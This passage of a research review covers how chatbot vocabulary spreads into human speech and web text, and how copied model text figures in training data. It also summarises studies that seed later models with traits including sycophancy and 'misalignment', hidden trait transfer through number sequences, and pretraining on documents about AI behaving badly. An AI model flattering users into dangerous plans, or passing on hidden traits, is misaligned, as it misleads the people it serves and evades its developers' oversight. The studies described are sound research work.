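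*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a far larger study that addresses that objection better. The researchers, who have since extended their data to April 2026, trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from audio and kept the 824,634 podcast episodes it classified as spontaneous. To find the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had OpenAI's models edit scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and recorded which words became more common, with "delve" ranking first.

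They then estimated how many episodes would have contained each word if ChatGPT had never appeared. The estimate for "delve" is a weighted average of the figures for other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. The team chose words whose use had risen and fallen with that of "delve" for six years before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes with "delve" was 44% above this estimate between the 13th and 18th months after the release. When the team ran the same procedure on 100 neutral words, none diverged as sharply from its estimate.

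The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts, at a little over 30%, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the evidence was strong for only 13. When Yakura and colleagues pretended that ChatGPT had been released at various earlier dates, the average jump disappeared, so it is unlikely that the words were just continuing an old trend.

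An experiment suggests that people can adopt a chatbot's word choices without noticing them. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same randomly assigned word from a pair of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment was a single session, so it did not measure whether the habit lasts until the next day.

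This is good evidence that people imitate model text, but weak evidence that they copy some words more readily than others. The chatbot used one word from each pair with some participants and the other word with the rest, so the overall result measures the effect of encountering a word, regardless of its appeal. The podcast findings leave the same doubt, because people who use ChatGPT encounter its most overused words most often, and those words could spread through repetition alone.

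Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates. ChatGPT had favoured all four words, so people may have kept some and dropped another, as selection would require. But later models also changed how often they used these words, which could have affected people's choices too.

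### Which chatbot a word came from

A word that spread from one company's chatbot could in principle give that company's model line an advantage, but not if all chatbots favour the word. Kobak and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish one model's influence from another's, and Holzwarth and colleagues use the same list of words. Anderson and colleagues took their list from earlier research on chatbot vocabulary and did not try to trace words to particular products.

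Yakura and colleagues come closest to tracing copied words to a particular model. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, most chatbot users used GPT-3.5, the model behind its free version, so a word that GPT-3.5 favoured and that spread in those months probably came from it. This inference rests on timing and market share, because the team measured the preferences of OpenAI's models only and would have missed a similar preference in a rival's model. They acknowledge that attribution has become harder now that people use many different chatbots. Their experiment does trace words to a single chatbot, but the researchers had told it which words to use.

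The preference for "delve" did not last across OpenAI's models. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times as high as in the originals. The ratio was about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. For GPT-5 it was 0.7, meaning the edited abstracts were less likely to contain the word than the originals. Speakers were still saying "delve" more than expected in 2024, but if ChatGPT influenced them, the influence came from particular versions rather than from a lasting feature of OpenAI's models.

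### Models change the choices and people choose

Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, proposes a way to fit these findings together, based on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's account of language change. In that account, a community's language is a pool of variants, such as rival words for the same thing. Each speaker builds a personal version of the language from the variants they encounter. Selection happens when speakers adopt some variants and not others, and the language changes when many speakers make the same choice.

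Han adds a step before speakers choose which variant to use. A language model learns from the writing of a whole population, training changes the proportions of the variants, and the model's output reaches millions of users. This changes how often each person meets each variant, though people still decide whether to use it. Han writes the probability of meeting variant *f* as P(*f* | *E*) without a model and P(*f* | *E*, *M*) with one, where *E* stands for everything else that shapes what a speaker hears and reads.

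Suppose "delve" makes up 5% of the verbs a student reads that mean "look into something". She then starts getting a fifth of her reading from a chatbot that uses "delve" 30% of the time, which doubles her exposure to the word, to 10%. If she now uses it twice as often herself, the chatbot has changed her language, but she has not favoured "delve" over other words. She would be selecting only if she took it up more or less readily than other words she reads equally often.

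In terms of copying advantage, Han proposes that models supply the volume of words and people select which ones to adopt. That explains why studies of words find so much imitation but little clear evidence that a trait is attractive in itself. It also allows for people turning against a word. Once listeners associate it with chatbots, it may sound formulaic or insincere, and speakers may drop it. Han expects some favoured words to become ordinary, some to boom and then collapse, and others never to catch on because a community already has its own habits.

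One of the four predictions Han derives from this account is that the more strongly a model favours a word, the more people should take it up. The podcast data fit this prediction, with the largest rises among the words ChatGPT favours most. But Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in words that ChatGPT avoids. If speakers simply followed the language they encountered, they should have used those words somewhat less, although the decline might be too thinly spread to detect.

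Two more predictions concern timing. When a new version of a model changes its vocabulary, people should follow after a delay, and the use of words that people come to recognise as typical of AI should level off or fall. The history of "delve" fits both predictions, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them. GPT-4o, which used the word less than GPT-3.5 had, became free to use at about the time the public was learning to see "delve" as a sign of AI. The evidence from written text is also ambiguous. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts in early 2025, but authors may have deleted it from drafts or their chatbots may have stopped supplying it. A better test would be a word that became widely known as a sign of AI while models kept using it.

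People seem to get better at recognising model-written text as they gain experience with chatbots. Trott describes a 2025 study in which nine people tried to tell model-written articles from human ones. The five who often used chatbots for writing were right 93% of the time on average, while the four with little experience were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. If regular users are the quickest to notice patterns in a chatbot's writing, heavy use could spread a word and also speed up the reaction against it.

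Han also predicts that people's language will become more uniform where a model's output is narrower than human usage. The spread of favoured words is not enough to show this, because a word can become common without displacing its alternatives. Trott recounts an experiment in which people wrote essays without help, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written without help, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. This suggests that the uniformity came from post-training, where the developer's raters had already chosen which outputs they preferred.

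Holzwarth and colleagues also found that, before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less than papers from English-speaking countries, but that this difference had almost gone by 2025. However, Bentley and colleagues found that the total vocabulary of arXiv abstracts grew faster after 2023 than expected from the earlier trend. Scientists may be using words typical of chatbots more often without giving up many of their own.

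## Does text that is widely copied count for more in training data?

Widely copied text can count for more in training data than text nobody copies, but deduplication and filtering usually keep its weight from rising in proportion to the number of copies. The data also includes a growing amount of model-written text that site owners publish directly, without any reader having chosen it.

### How much of the web contains model text

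*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate so far of how many web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and considered only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

In August 2026, about 24% of pages did. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

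Few web pages state whether a model wrote them, so the team used two detectors. The main one, from the company Pangram, is a small open language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. The other, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is by comparing how badly one language model predicts the text with how badly it predicts the guesses of a second, closely related model. Model-written text tends to get a low score because it contains few surprising words.

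Both detectors make mistakes. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly every flag on them is an error. The Pangram model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from that period and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It detected 72% of the AI-generated texts in a standard English benchmark, but only 36% of those in other languages.

Anyone who knows these error rates can correct for them. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *e* of human pages and correctly flags a share *s* of AI pages. If the true share of AI pages is *p*, the share it flags overall is

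*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, so that *p* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*).

With *e* at 4.5% and *s* at 72%, if the detector flagged 20% of pages in a crawl, the true share would be about 23%. Visokay and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model on the same principle, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

The weak point is *s*, the catch rate. No labelled sample of current AI-written web pages exists, so the team took the rate from benchmarks, which include a good deal of text from 2023 models. In the web data, a drop in the catch rate would look much like a drop in the amount of AI text. If text from newer models is harder to detect, the true share is probably above 24%. Binoculars does little to guard against this error because, according to the fitted model, it flagged AI-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones.

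Estimates of the AI share are higher for new pages. Visokay and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly half for new English-language articles, from the company Graphite, and one of about 35% for newly archived English pages by mid-2025, based on the Internet Archive. A crawl also picks up many pages that are years old, so the 24% figure is closer to what a developer would find in a recent snapshot.

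### Why a quarter of pages is not a quarter of the training text

Models train on tokens, and pages differ in length. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30% of pages with 300 words or more, compared with roughly 16% of shorter ones. If that difference is real, the AI share of words is higher than the AI share of pages. However, they assumed that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, and detectors usually do worse on short texts. A page also counts in full even if a model only edited it, so the page share overstates the share of words that models wrote.

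The age of the crawls matters more. The growth rates imply that under 3% of English-only pages contained AI text in February 2023, and about 16% in January 2025. The crawls behind Olmo 3 ended in 2024, so the share in its starting pool must have been well below 16%. Developers who add recent snapshots will have a higher share of AI text, but older snapshots remain available and dilute it.

Sources other than web pages dilute the AI text further, and deduplication and quality filtering can then change its share in either direction.

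### Model text is most common where few people link

Pages with AI text are more common on sites that few others link to. One might expect the reverse if readers' enthusiasm explained most of the model text on the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is high when many sites link to a site, especially high-scoring ones. In the top tier, a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia and WordPress.org, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the lowest tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites and makes up 90% of all sites, the figure was 27.5%.

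Differences in language, page length and type of web address explained very little of this gap. The two lowest tiers held about 71% of the pages in August 2026 and accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

This suggests that most model text reached the web because publishing it was cheap (migration, in evolutionary terms), and only a small part because readers passed it on. The method can't detect most copying by readers, so this result doesn't refute the claim that people copy some model text more than other model text. The detectors score whole pages, so a journalist's article that quotes one line from a chatbot would normally be classified as human-written. A famous line could appear in ten thousand such articles without raising the estimate. Many social media platforms, where people post chatbot replies, are also largely absent from Common Crawl.

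Links are also an imperfect sign of approval. PageRank applies to the whole site, and popular sites have often built up links over many years, so an excellent AI-written essay on a new blog would be in the lowest tier.

Site owners provide better evidence that volume is the main cause. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl by whether a model had written most of their prose. It ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages from each site and fed the spread of scores to a simple classifier. Combining pages was far more reliable than judging a single page. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones.

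Machine-written sites made up 2.0% of the sample in late 2022 and 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The later figure is a lower bound, because He and Govindan's method missed all 67 sites they made in September 2026 with the latest AI tool from the web-hosting company Wix.

Much of this publishing seems to be done for money. About 80% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, compared with 60% of the other sites. Eighteen sites shared one advertising account and together had more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes, and each site credited all its posts to one invented author. Another 32 near-identical sites linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings, so some of the links on the web are sold.

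### What deduplication does to a popular text

Quotations in different articles can stay in the training data even when reposts of the same page are removed, as with the apology line in the first section. The developer's settings determine how much text two pages can share before one is removed.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used settings modelled on published pipelines. The first check splits each document into overlapping windows of 40 tokens. It then divides the number of windows that two documents share by the number of distinct windows across both, and removes the later document if the result is above 0.5.

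Two blog posts of 300 tokens each have 261 windows apiece. If both quote the same 100-token reply from a chatbot, they share 61 of their 461 distinct windows, which gives a score of 0.13, and both posts are kept. One post would be dropped only if the shared passage reached 214 tokens, more than two thirds of each post. A single quoted sentence usually has no effect on the score because it is shorter than one window.

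The second check compares meanings by representing each document as a list of numbers. It removes any document whose similarity to an earlier one is above 0.95, where 1 means identical. This can catch a close paraphrase of a whole page, but an article that borrows one idea or a tone of voice will usually pass.

The number of copies on the web can therefore be a bad guide to the number in the corpus. Suppose that people repost chatbot answer A in full on 100 sites and quote it in five articles, while answer B gets only ten reposts but appears in 20 articles:

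| | Full reposts | Articles quoting it | Pages on the web, with the original | Pages after deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 100 | 5 | 106 | 6 |
| Answer B | 10 | 20 | 31 | 21 |

A appears on more than three times as many web pages as B, but in the corpus B's pages outnumber A's by more than three to one. A useful measure of copying advantage for training data would count only the copies that people embed in new text.

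Imitations get past the check for shared windows even more easily, because a new post written in a chatbot's style matches no other document. If a chatbot answers the same question for a thousand people in slightly different words and they all post their answers, the check may keep every one. The owner of the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites could fill a corpus this way even if no reader copied anything.

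### Popularity as a condition of entry

Some developers have used popularity to choose training pages. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI used the votes as a sign of which pages were worth reading.

A threshold like this can magnify a small advantage. Suppose a page needs three votes to qualify, votes arrive independently, and an ordinary page gets one on average. About 8% of ordinary pages will qualify. If pages with a certain trait get 1.2 votes on average, about 12% of them will qualify, so 20% more votes makes a page 50% more likely to be collected. Votes beyond the threshold make no difference, so a link with three karma qualified just as one with 30,000 did.

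Votes can also mislead developers. People may upvote a link because the page is absurd, and a vote count doesn't separate those votes from the ones given in admiration.

Common Crawl, by contrast, archives huge numbers of pages that hardly anyone links to. The top PageRank tier holds about 4% of the eligible pages across all the snapshots but 30% of the total PageRank. If a developer sampled pages in proportion to PageRank, the share with AI text in August 2026 would be between 16% and 21% instead of 24%, assuming the middle tiers fall between their neighbours. Selecting pages by popularity would therefore include less model text overall, but give readers more influence over which model text was included.

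Search engines influence a page's popularity before anyone copies it, because people can only quote or link to pages they have found. In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing. A machine-written site appeared in the first ten results for 44% of them. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at an average position of 11.7 compared with 11.2.

He and Govindan cite experiments in which search systems based on neural networks ranked machine-written passages above human ones, while systems that match keywords did not. If commercial search engines did the same, more readers would see model text and might quote it or link to it more often. The Bing results show no sign of such a preference, although they compare whole sites rather than matched passages on the same subject.

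### Do quality filters prefer model-like prose?

Quality filters remove so much text that even a mild preference could outweigh any difference in copying. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, simple rules on such things as language and repetition left 13% of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl from before 2023. Deduplication and a quality classifier then reduced this to 2.1%.

If such a pipeline kept 4% of pages written in one style and 2% of all others, one pass would double the odds that a page is in that style. Copying that multiplied those odds by 1.2 each generation would take about four generations to double them.

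The quality classifier in that pipeline may have a preference of this kind. It comes from DCLM, a public project for comparing ways of selecting training data. Like the Olmo team, DCLM's developers trained their classifier partly on chatbot text, in this case requests paired with a model's answers (instruction data). A web page that reads like a helpful chatbot answer may therefore score well, whether a person or a model wrote it.

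If so, the filter would favour text by people who imitate models as well as text by the models themselves. It would also favour the general chatbot style, which most companies' models share, more than traits specific to one model.

The simpler rules do little to keep out model-written text. Before looking for machine-written sites, He and Govindan ran every page through the quality filter from Dolma, an open training corpus. This filter drops lines that don't end in punctuation and rejects pages with heavy repetition, few common English words or too many bullet points. Every machine-written site they counted had at least 15 pages that passed.

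English pages with at least 200 tokens also pass the Dolma filter slightly more often than they used to. In a sample from 2014, 79% passed, compared with 85% in the sample from 2020 to 2026. Machine-written prose may have contributed to the rise, but web design and the crawler changed over the same period, so this is weak evidence.

For a more direct comparison, Tripto and colleagues collected popular comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had language models write comments on the same videos. In the simplest version, one model wrote all the comments on a video. In the most varied version, about 15 models from different companies each wrote about a particular topic, such as the sound quality of a phone or a joke familiar to the channel's viewers.

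The team joined short comments into longer documents and put them through five steps that developers use for pretraining data. Two were the deduplication checks. The other three removed the least readable 1% of documents, documents with strange characters or spacing, and documents that were unusually easy or hard for GPT-2 to predict.

Human comments and the most varied model comments were kept most often. The check for shared windows removed nothing, so the differences came from the later steps. A separate quality classifier rated most single-model documents medium, while its ratings of human documents varied more. A classifier for educational value gave all the sets similar, mostly low scores.

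In this test, sounding like a typical chatbot was no advantage. One model's comments resemble each other more than different models' comments do, and the second deduplication check penalises similarity. This could limit the spread of the formulas a model uses most, because this kind of filter removes more of a formula as it becomes more common, provided that whole documents come to resemble each other.

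The comparison has several weaknesses. Tripto and colleagues had already removed spam, toxic comments and duplicates from the human set. They also joined the most varied model comments into documents of about 40 words, compared with about 200 for human comments, and document length can affect readability and predictability scores. All the human comments were among the top-ranked on their videos, so the test can't show whether popular comments survive better than unpopular ones. YouTube comments are also very different from the explanatory prose that chatbots specialise in.

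A better test of the DCLM classifier would pair human and model pages of the same length on the same subject. If the model pages passed more often, the next test would be whether human pages in a chatbot-like style did too.

### Removing text that looks machine-written

A developer could try to keep model text out by running a detector over the whole crawl. But with the Pangram model at the settings in the study by Visokay and colleagues, the developer would lose more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages and still keep a good deal of AI text.

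Better detectors exist but are expensive. He and Govindan found that Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages they tested, half of them from the new Wix sites. They estimated that checking 15 pages on each of 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars. At those rates, checking the 9.67 billion pages in the Olmo web pool would cost more than $600 million with Pangram and about $2 million with Binoculars. A large developer could presumably negotiate a lower price or train its own detector.

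Such a filter would also remove the model text with the most recognisable habits and keep the text that could pass for human. A word like "delve" could then make up a smaller share of the training data because it is so typical of chatbots, no matter how often people copied it.

The effect would also differ between companies. When He and Govindan generated test sites with models released in 2026, their Binoculars method missed every site by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, but caught most of those by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They made only seven sites with each model, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a developer who filtered training data with this detector would let through far more text from some model lines than from others, giving those lines more weight in the corpus for a reason unrelated to copying.

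### If developers stop filtering

*A Bitter Lesson* reports that a large enough model can do better without filters, so they may matter less in future. In the same experiments, even adding pages with their words in random order eventually improved the predictions of a model with 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Scrambled pages still show which words tend to occur together.

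Without filters, quality classifiers would no longer affect corpus weight. If developers also stopped deduplicating, the number of copies would affect it again. The hundred reposts of answer A in the table would count, and so would the 290,000 posts on the recipe and lifestyle sites.

Unfiltered data does not look likely to overtake filtered data soon. *A Bitter Lesson* extrapolates from its smaller experiments that an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens may overtake a filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would have to train on the whole pool nearly 700 times to use that much computation. The pool dates from before 2023 and contains very little chatbot text. An unfiltered crawl from 2026 would contain far more, and the experiments do not show whether models would benefit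 from it in the same way.

### What the leading developers don't disclose

To calculate how much a copied text counts in the training data, an outsider would need to know the developer's deduplication thresholds, the examples behind its quality classifiers and how many times it repeats each source. It would also help to know how much of the corpus comes from crawls after 2022 and whether the developer removes suspected AI text. The Allen Institute publishes such details, but the companies behind the leading commercial models generally do not. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, narrows down what the company could have collected but not how often the model was trained on it.

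The missing details could make a large difference. If 24% of the pages in a crawl contain model text, those pages would make up about 14% of the corpus when the pipeline keeps them half as often as other pages, and about 39% when it keeps them twice as often.

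## Do later models take on the traits of the text they are trained on?

Later models usually take on traits of the text they learn from, but they rarely show them more strongly than the model that wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it over many generations of models.

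### Seven traits over many generations

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait and then trained a series of successors, each on text from the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, "misalignment" and "bliss". The team seeded misalignment with reckless financial advice. Bliss was a mystical and effusive tone that resembles some of the personas users have shared online.

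The team first fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples of the trait to produce the seed model. The seed model then responded to new prompts, and its responses became the training data for the next model. In the basic version, every new model started from the initial model, which had not learned the trait, so the trait could pass to the next model only through the text.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's responses to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. If *s*(*M*) is the trait score of a model *M*, the change by cycle *j* is

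Δ*ⱼ* = *s*(*Mⱼ*) − *s*(*M*seed).

Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if Δ*ⱼ* reached 15 points at any cycle from the fourth onwards. They chose 15 to stay above the noise in the scoring. A single high score is enough, so if anything this rule overstates how often traits grew.

They used three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the new model learned to reproduce its predecessor's replies to people asking for advice. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from free-form documents its predecessor had written from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. This method is the closest of the three to pretraining on web pages. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from pairs of replies, with the latest model's reply preferred and the initial model's rejected. DPO makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one,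 with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

| Training | Starting point of each cycle | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | Initial model | Mostly persisted or decayed |
| Documents | Initial model | Mostly persisted or decayed, with amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly no amplification |
| DPO | Previous model | Often amplified |

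The document runs covered three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the 12 cases of amplification involved bliss, five involved NVIDIA and two involved misalignment. The NVIDIA score measured general caution because the team thought an opinion about one company was too narrow to survive many cycles.

Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. In one chat model, superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 replies per cycle, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle with 26 seed examples. Larger datasets made traits more stable but not stronger. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each model trained on 250 or 1,000 replies, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

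Roe and colleagues then repeated chat runs that had shown amplification, using the same settings but new random numbers. When they kept the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the seed model as well, it grew in one of 170, partly because many retrained seed models barely acquired the trait. For hopelessness, two training examples could make the difference between a faint trait and a strong one. Even so, much of the original amplification seems to have been luck, as one would expect when each generation has only a few dozen texts.

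Amplification was reliable only when DPO continued from the previous model's weights. Bliss and superstitious optimism then rose over successive cycles, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. A model that continued from its previous weights but trained on its own documents showed no significant amplification. Amplification also required a repeated preference for the newest outputs, with each round of training adding to the last. Ferbach and colleagues' theory of repeated picking describes a similar build-up.

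Strong amplification usually made the models worse at answering. One optimistic chat model ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis. The DPO models kept fairly high coherence scores, but their sentences became very short. A developer would probably notice these problems before releasing a model. Some sycophantic models would be harder to catch, because they stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

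### Persistence is enough for inheritance

If people copy text with a certain trait more than other text, selection can make that trait more common even when later models show it no more strongly than earlier ones. So the finding that traits rarely grow stronger by themselves is compatible with the suspicion that training favours some outputs.

The experiment does not support that suspicion either, because nobody chose replies for being memorable or useful. The chat and document models trained on whatever their predecessors wrote, and the DPO models were trained to prefer the newest replies regardless of what they said.

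Decay raises the copying advantage that a trait needs to spread. The earlier calculations assumed that a trait is as common in a model's output as in its training text. Suppose instead that the model shows a rare trait only 90% as often as its training text does. A copying advantage of 1.2 then multiplies the trait's frequency by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, in each generation, even if all the text comes from the loop. At 80%, the factor is 0.96 and the trait declines.

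Reference data makes it even harder for a trait to spread. With perfect retention and 10% reference data, the trait in the earlier example eventually reached 41% of the corpus. With 90% retention, the product is 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.97, which is below 1, so the trait would stay rare. We can't get the true retention rate from the scores that Roe and colleagues report, because those scores measure how strongly a model expresses a trait, not how often the trait appears in its output.

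### What repeated training does to language

Some features of language disappear under repeated training even though nobody selects against them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) explain this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* using research on iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns a language from the previous person's output. In theory, if each learner applies the same prior expectations to the evidence, the language moves towards them. Guo and colleagues tested whether this could predict the course of model collapse, the gradual loss of variety and quality when models train on model output.

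Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each time starting from the original base model and using 50,000 passages. They ran every condition five times. With no filtering, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions in LLaMA-2's output kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verb forms in English became 43% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

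Constructions that depend on context or emphasis, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. This could affect quotability, since striking lines often rely on emphasis, and the memorable film lines in the earlier study used less common words. If pretraining has the same effect, models would tend to lose some of the features that make people quote a line, and copying would have to offset that loss.

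Unlike Roe and colleagues, this team did make texts compete for places in the next training set. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, on a scale where higher numbers mean a closer match. In LLaMA-2's original training text the score was 0.41, and after ten generations it depended on which passages the next model saw:

| Passages kept in each generation | Score after ten generations |
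|---|---|
| All | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The best 70% | 0.48 |

A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions about them, whether they contradicted themselves and how well they could be summarised. Discarding 30% of the text at random had no clear effect, but discarding the worst 30% preserved a feature that the models otherwise lost. This is good evidence that selecting texts between generations can change which traits later models take on. However, the filter selected for clear communication, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of popularity.

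Guo and colleagues put most weight on the finding that, without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 in the third generation before falling. Their theory predicts this pattern, but ordinary accounts of collapse do not. To check that the models were not just cleaning up messy text, they repeated the test with artificially regular passages. The score rose again, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak support for the theory with five runs per condition.

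The human text in the mixture also affects what changes. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations with models of one to two billion parameters. For each generation, they fine-tuned one of four base models from different developers on a sample from a growing pool of posts. They then added new human posts and some of the model's output to the pool.

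A collection of tweets lost almost no quality or diversity when models wrote one sixteenth of the new posts. The losses were greater at one eighth and one quarter, and levelled off at about half. The exact proportions depended on the dataset, but the pattern fits the theoretical result that reference data limits how far a training loop can move.

The team divided text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each to find out which kinds of human text were most vulnerable. Quality fell further where the human text had a more varied vocabulary, and less where it was better to begin with or covered a wider range of meanings. These are correlations across clusters, so an unmeasured, related feature could explain some of them.

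Kovač and colleagues also trained models on text from all three sites together and asked them to write posts for each. Of the 21 statistically significant links between the human text and the later changes, only three linked text from one site to changes in posts for another. If individual traits behave the same way, a chatbot phrase that people copy on Reddit may mainly affect how later models write Reddit posts, and affect a chatbot's replies less than we would expect from its frequency in the corpus.

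In another experiment, the team varied the political slant of tweets by US senators. Strongly partisan collections became more neutral over the generations. Moderately left-wing collections moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones also ended up leaning left. Nobody had picked tweets for their politics, so these shifts came from how the models learned rather than from selection by readers. Someone who compared only the first and last models could easily mistake the shifts for a copying advantage.

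### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can sometimes pick up a trait from text that does not visibly contain it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

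Cloud and colleagues observed this transfer of traits reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that they found the trait passes only if teacher and student share a base model. It also cites evidence that most of the effect depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

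*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why the base model matters. A trait corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activity, and shifting the activity in that direction makes the model better at predicting text from a teacher with the trait. This improvement is most reliable when the direction and the text come from the same model. A different model represents the trait differently, so training on the teacher's numbers pushes it less towards the trait.

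Changes to the training method or the prompt can easily weaken or remove the effect. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Traits passed best at intermediate ranks and did not pass at all when the team updated every weight in the model. One Qwen model named wolves 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but only 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training.

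Results also differ between models and traits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. The copying is also inexact. In 75% of the 900 tests in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), some other answer gained more than the teacher's preference. That answer was often related to the preference, such as a similar colour.

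Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for traits that spread through the web. Pretraining updates every weight. Readers also can't prefer a text for a trait they can't see, so a hidden trait would spread only if people copied the text for some other reason. It would then mostly affect models with the same base as the one that wrote the text, usually models from the same developer. Even that developer's next model may not pick up the trait if it is pretrained from scratch.

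Visible traits can pass between models that don't share a base model. Grok picked up a refusal that mentioned OpenAI, and Kovač and colleagues ran chains that passed text between models from four developers.

### Post-training can remove a trait or add one

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much of what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, the team added model-written documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens.

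The researchers then gave each model a series of scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good and a bad action. The added documents covered most of the scenarios, but the team held some back to see whether the effect would generalise. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios held back |
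|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. The effect of seeing good behaviour in pretraining persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good behaviour chose the bad action 9% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

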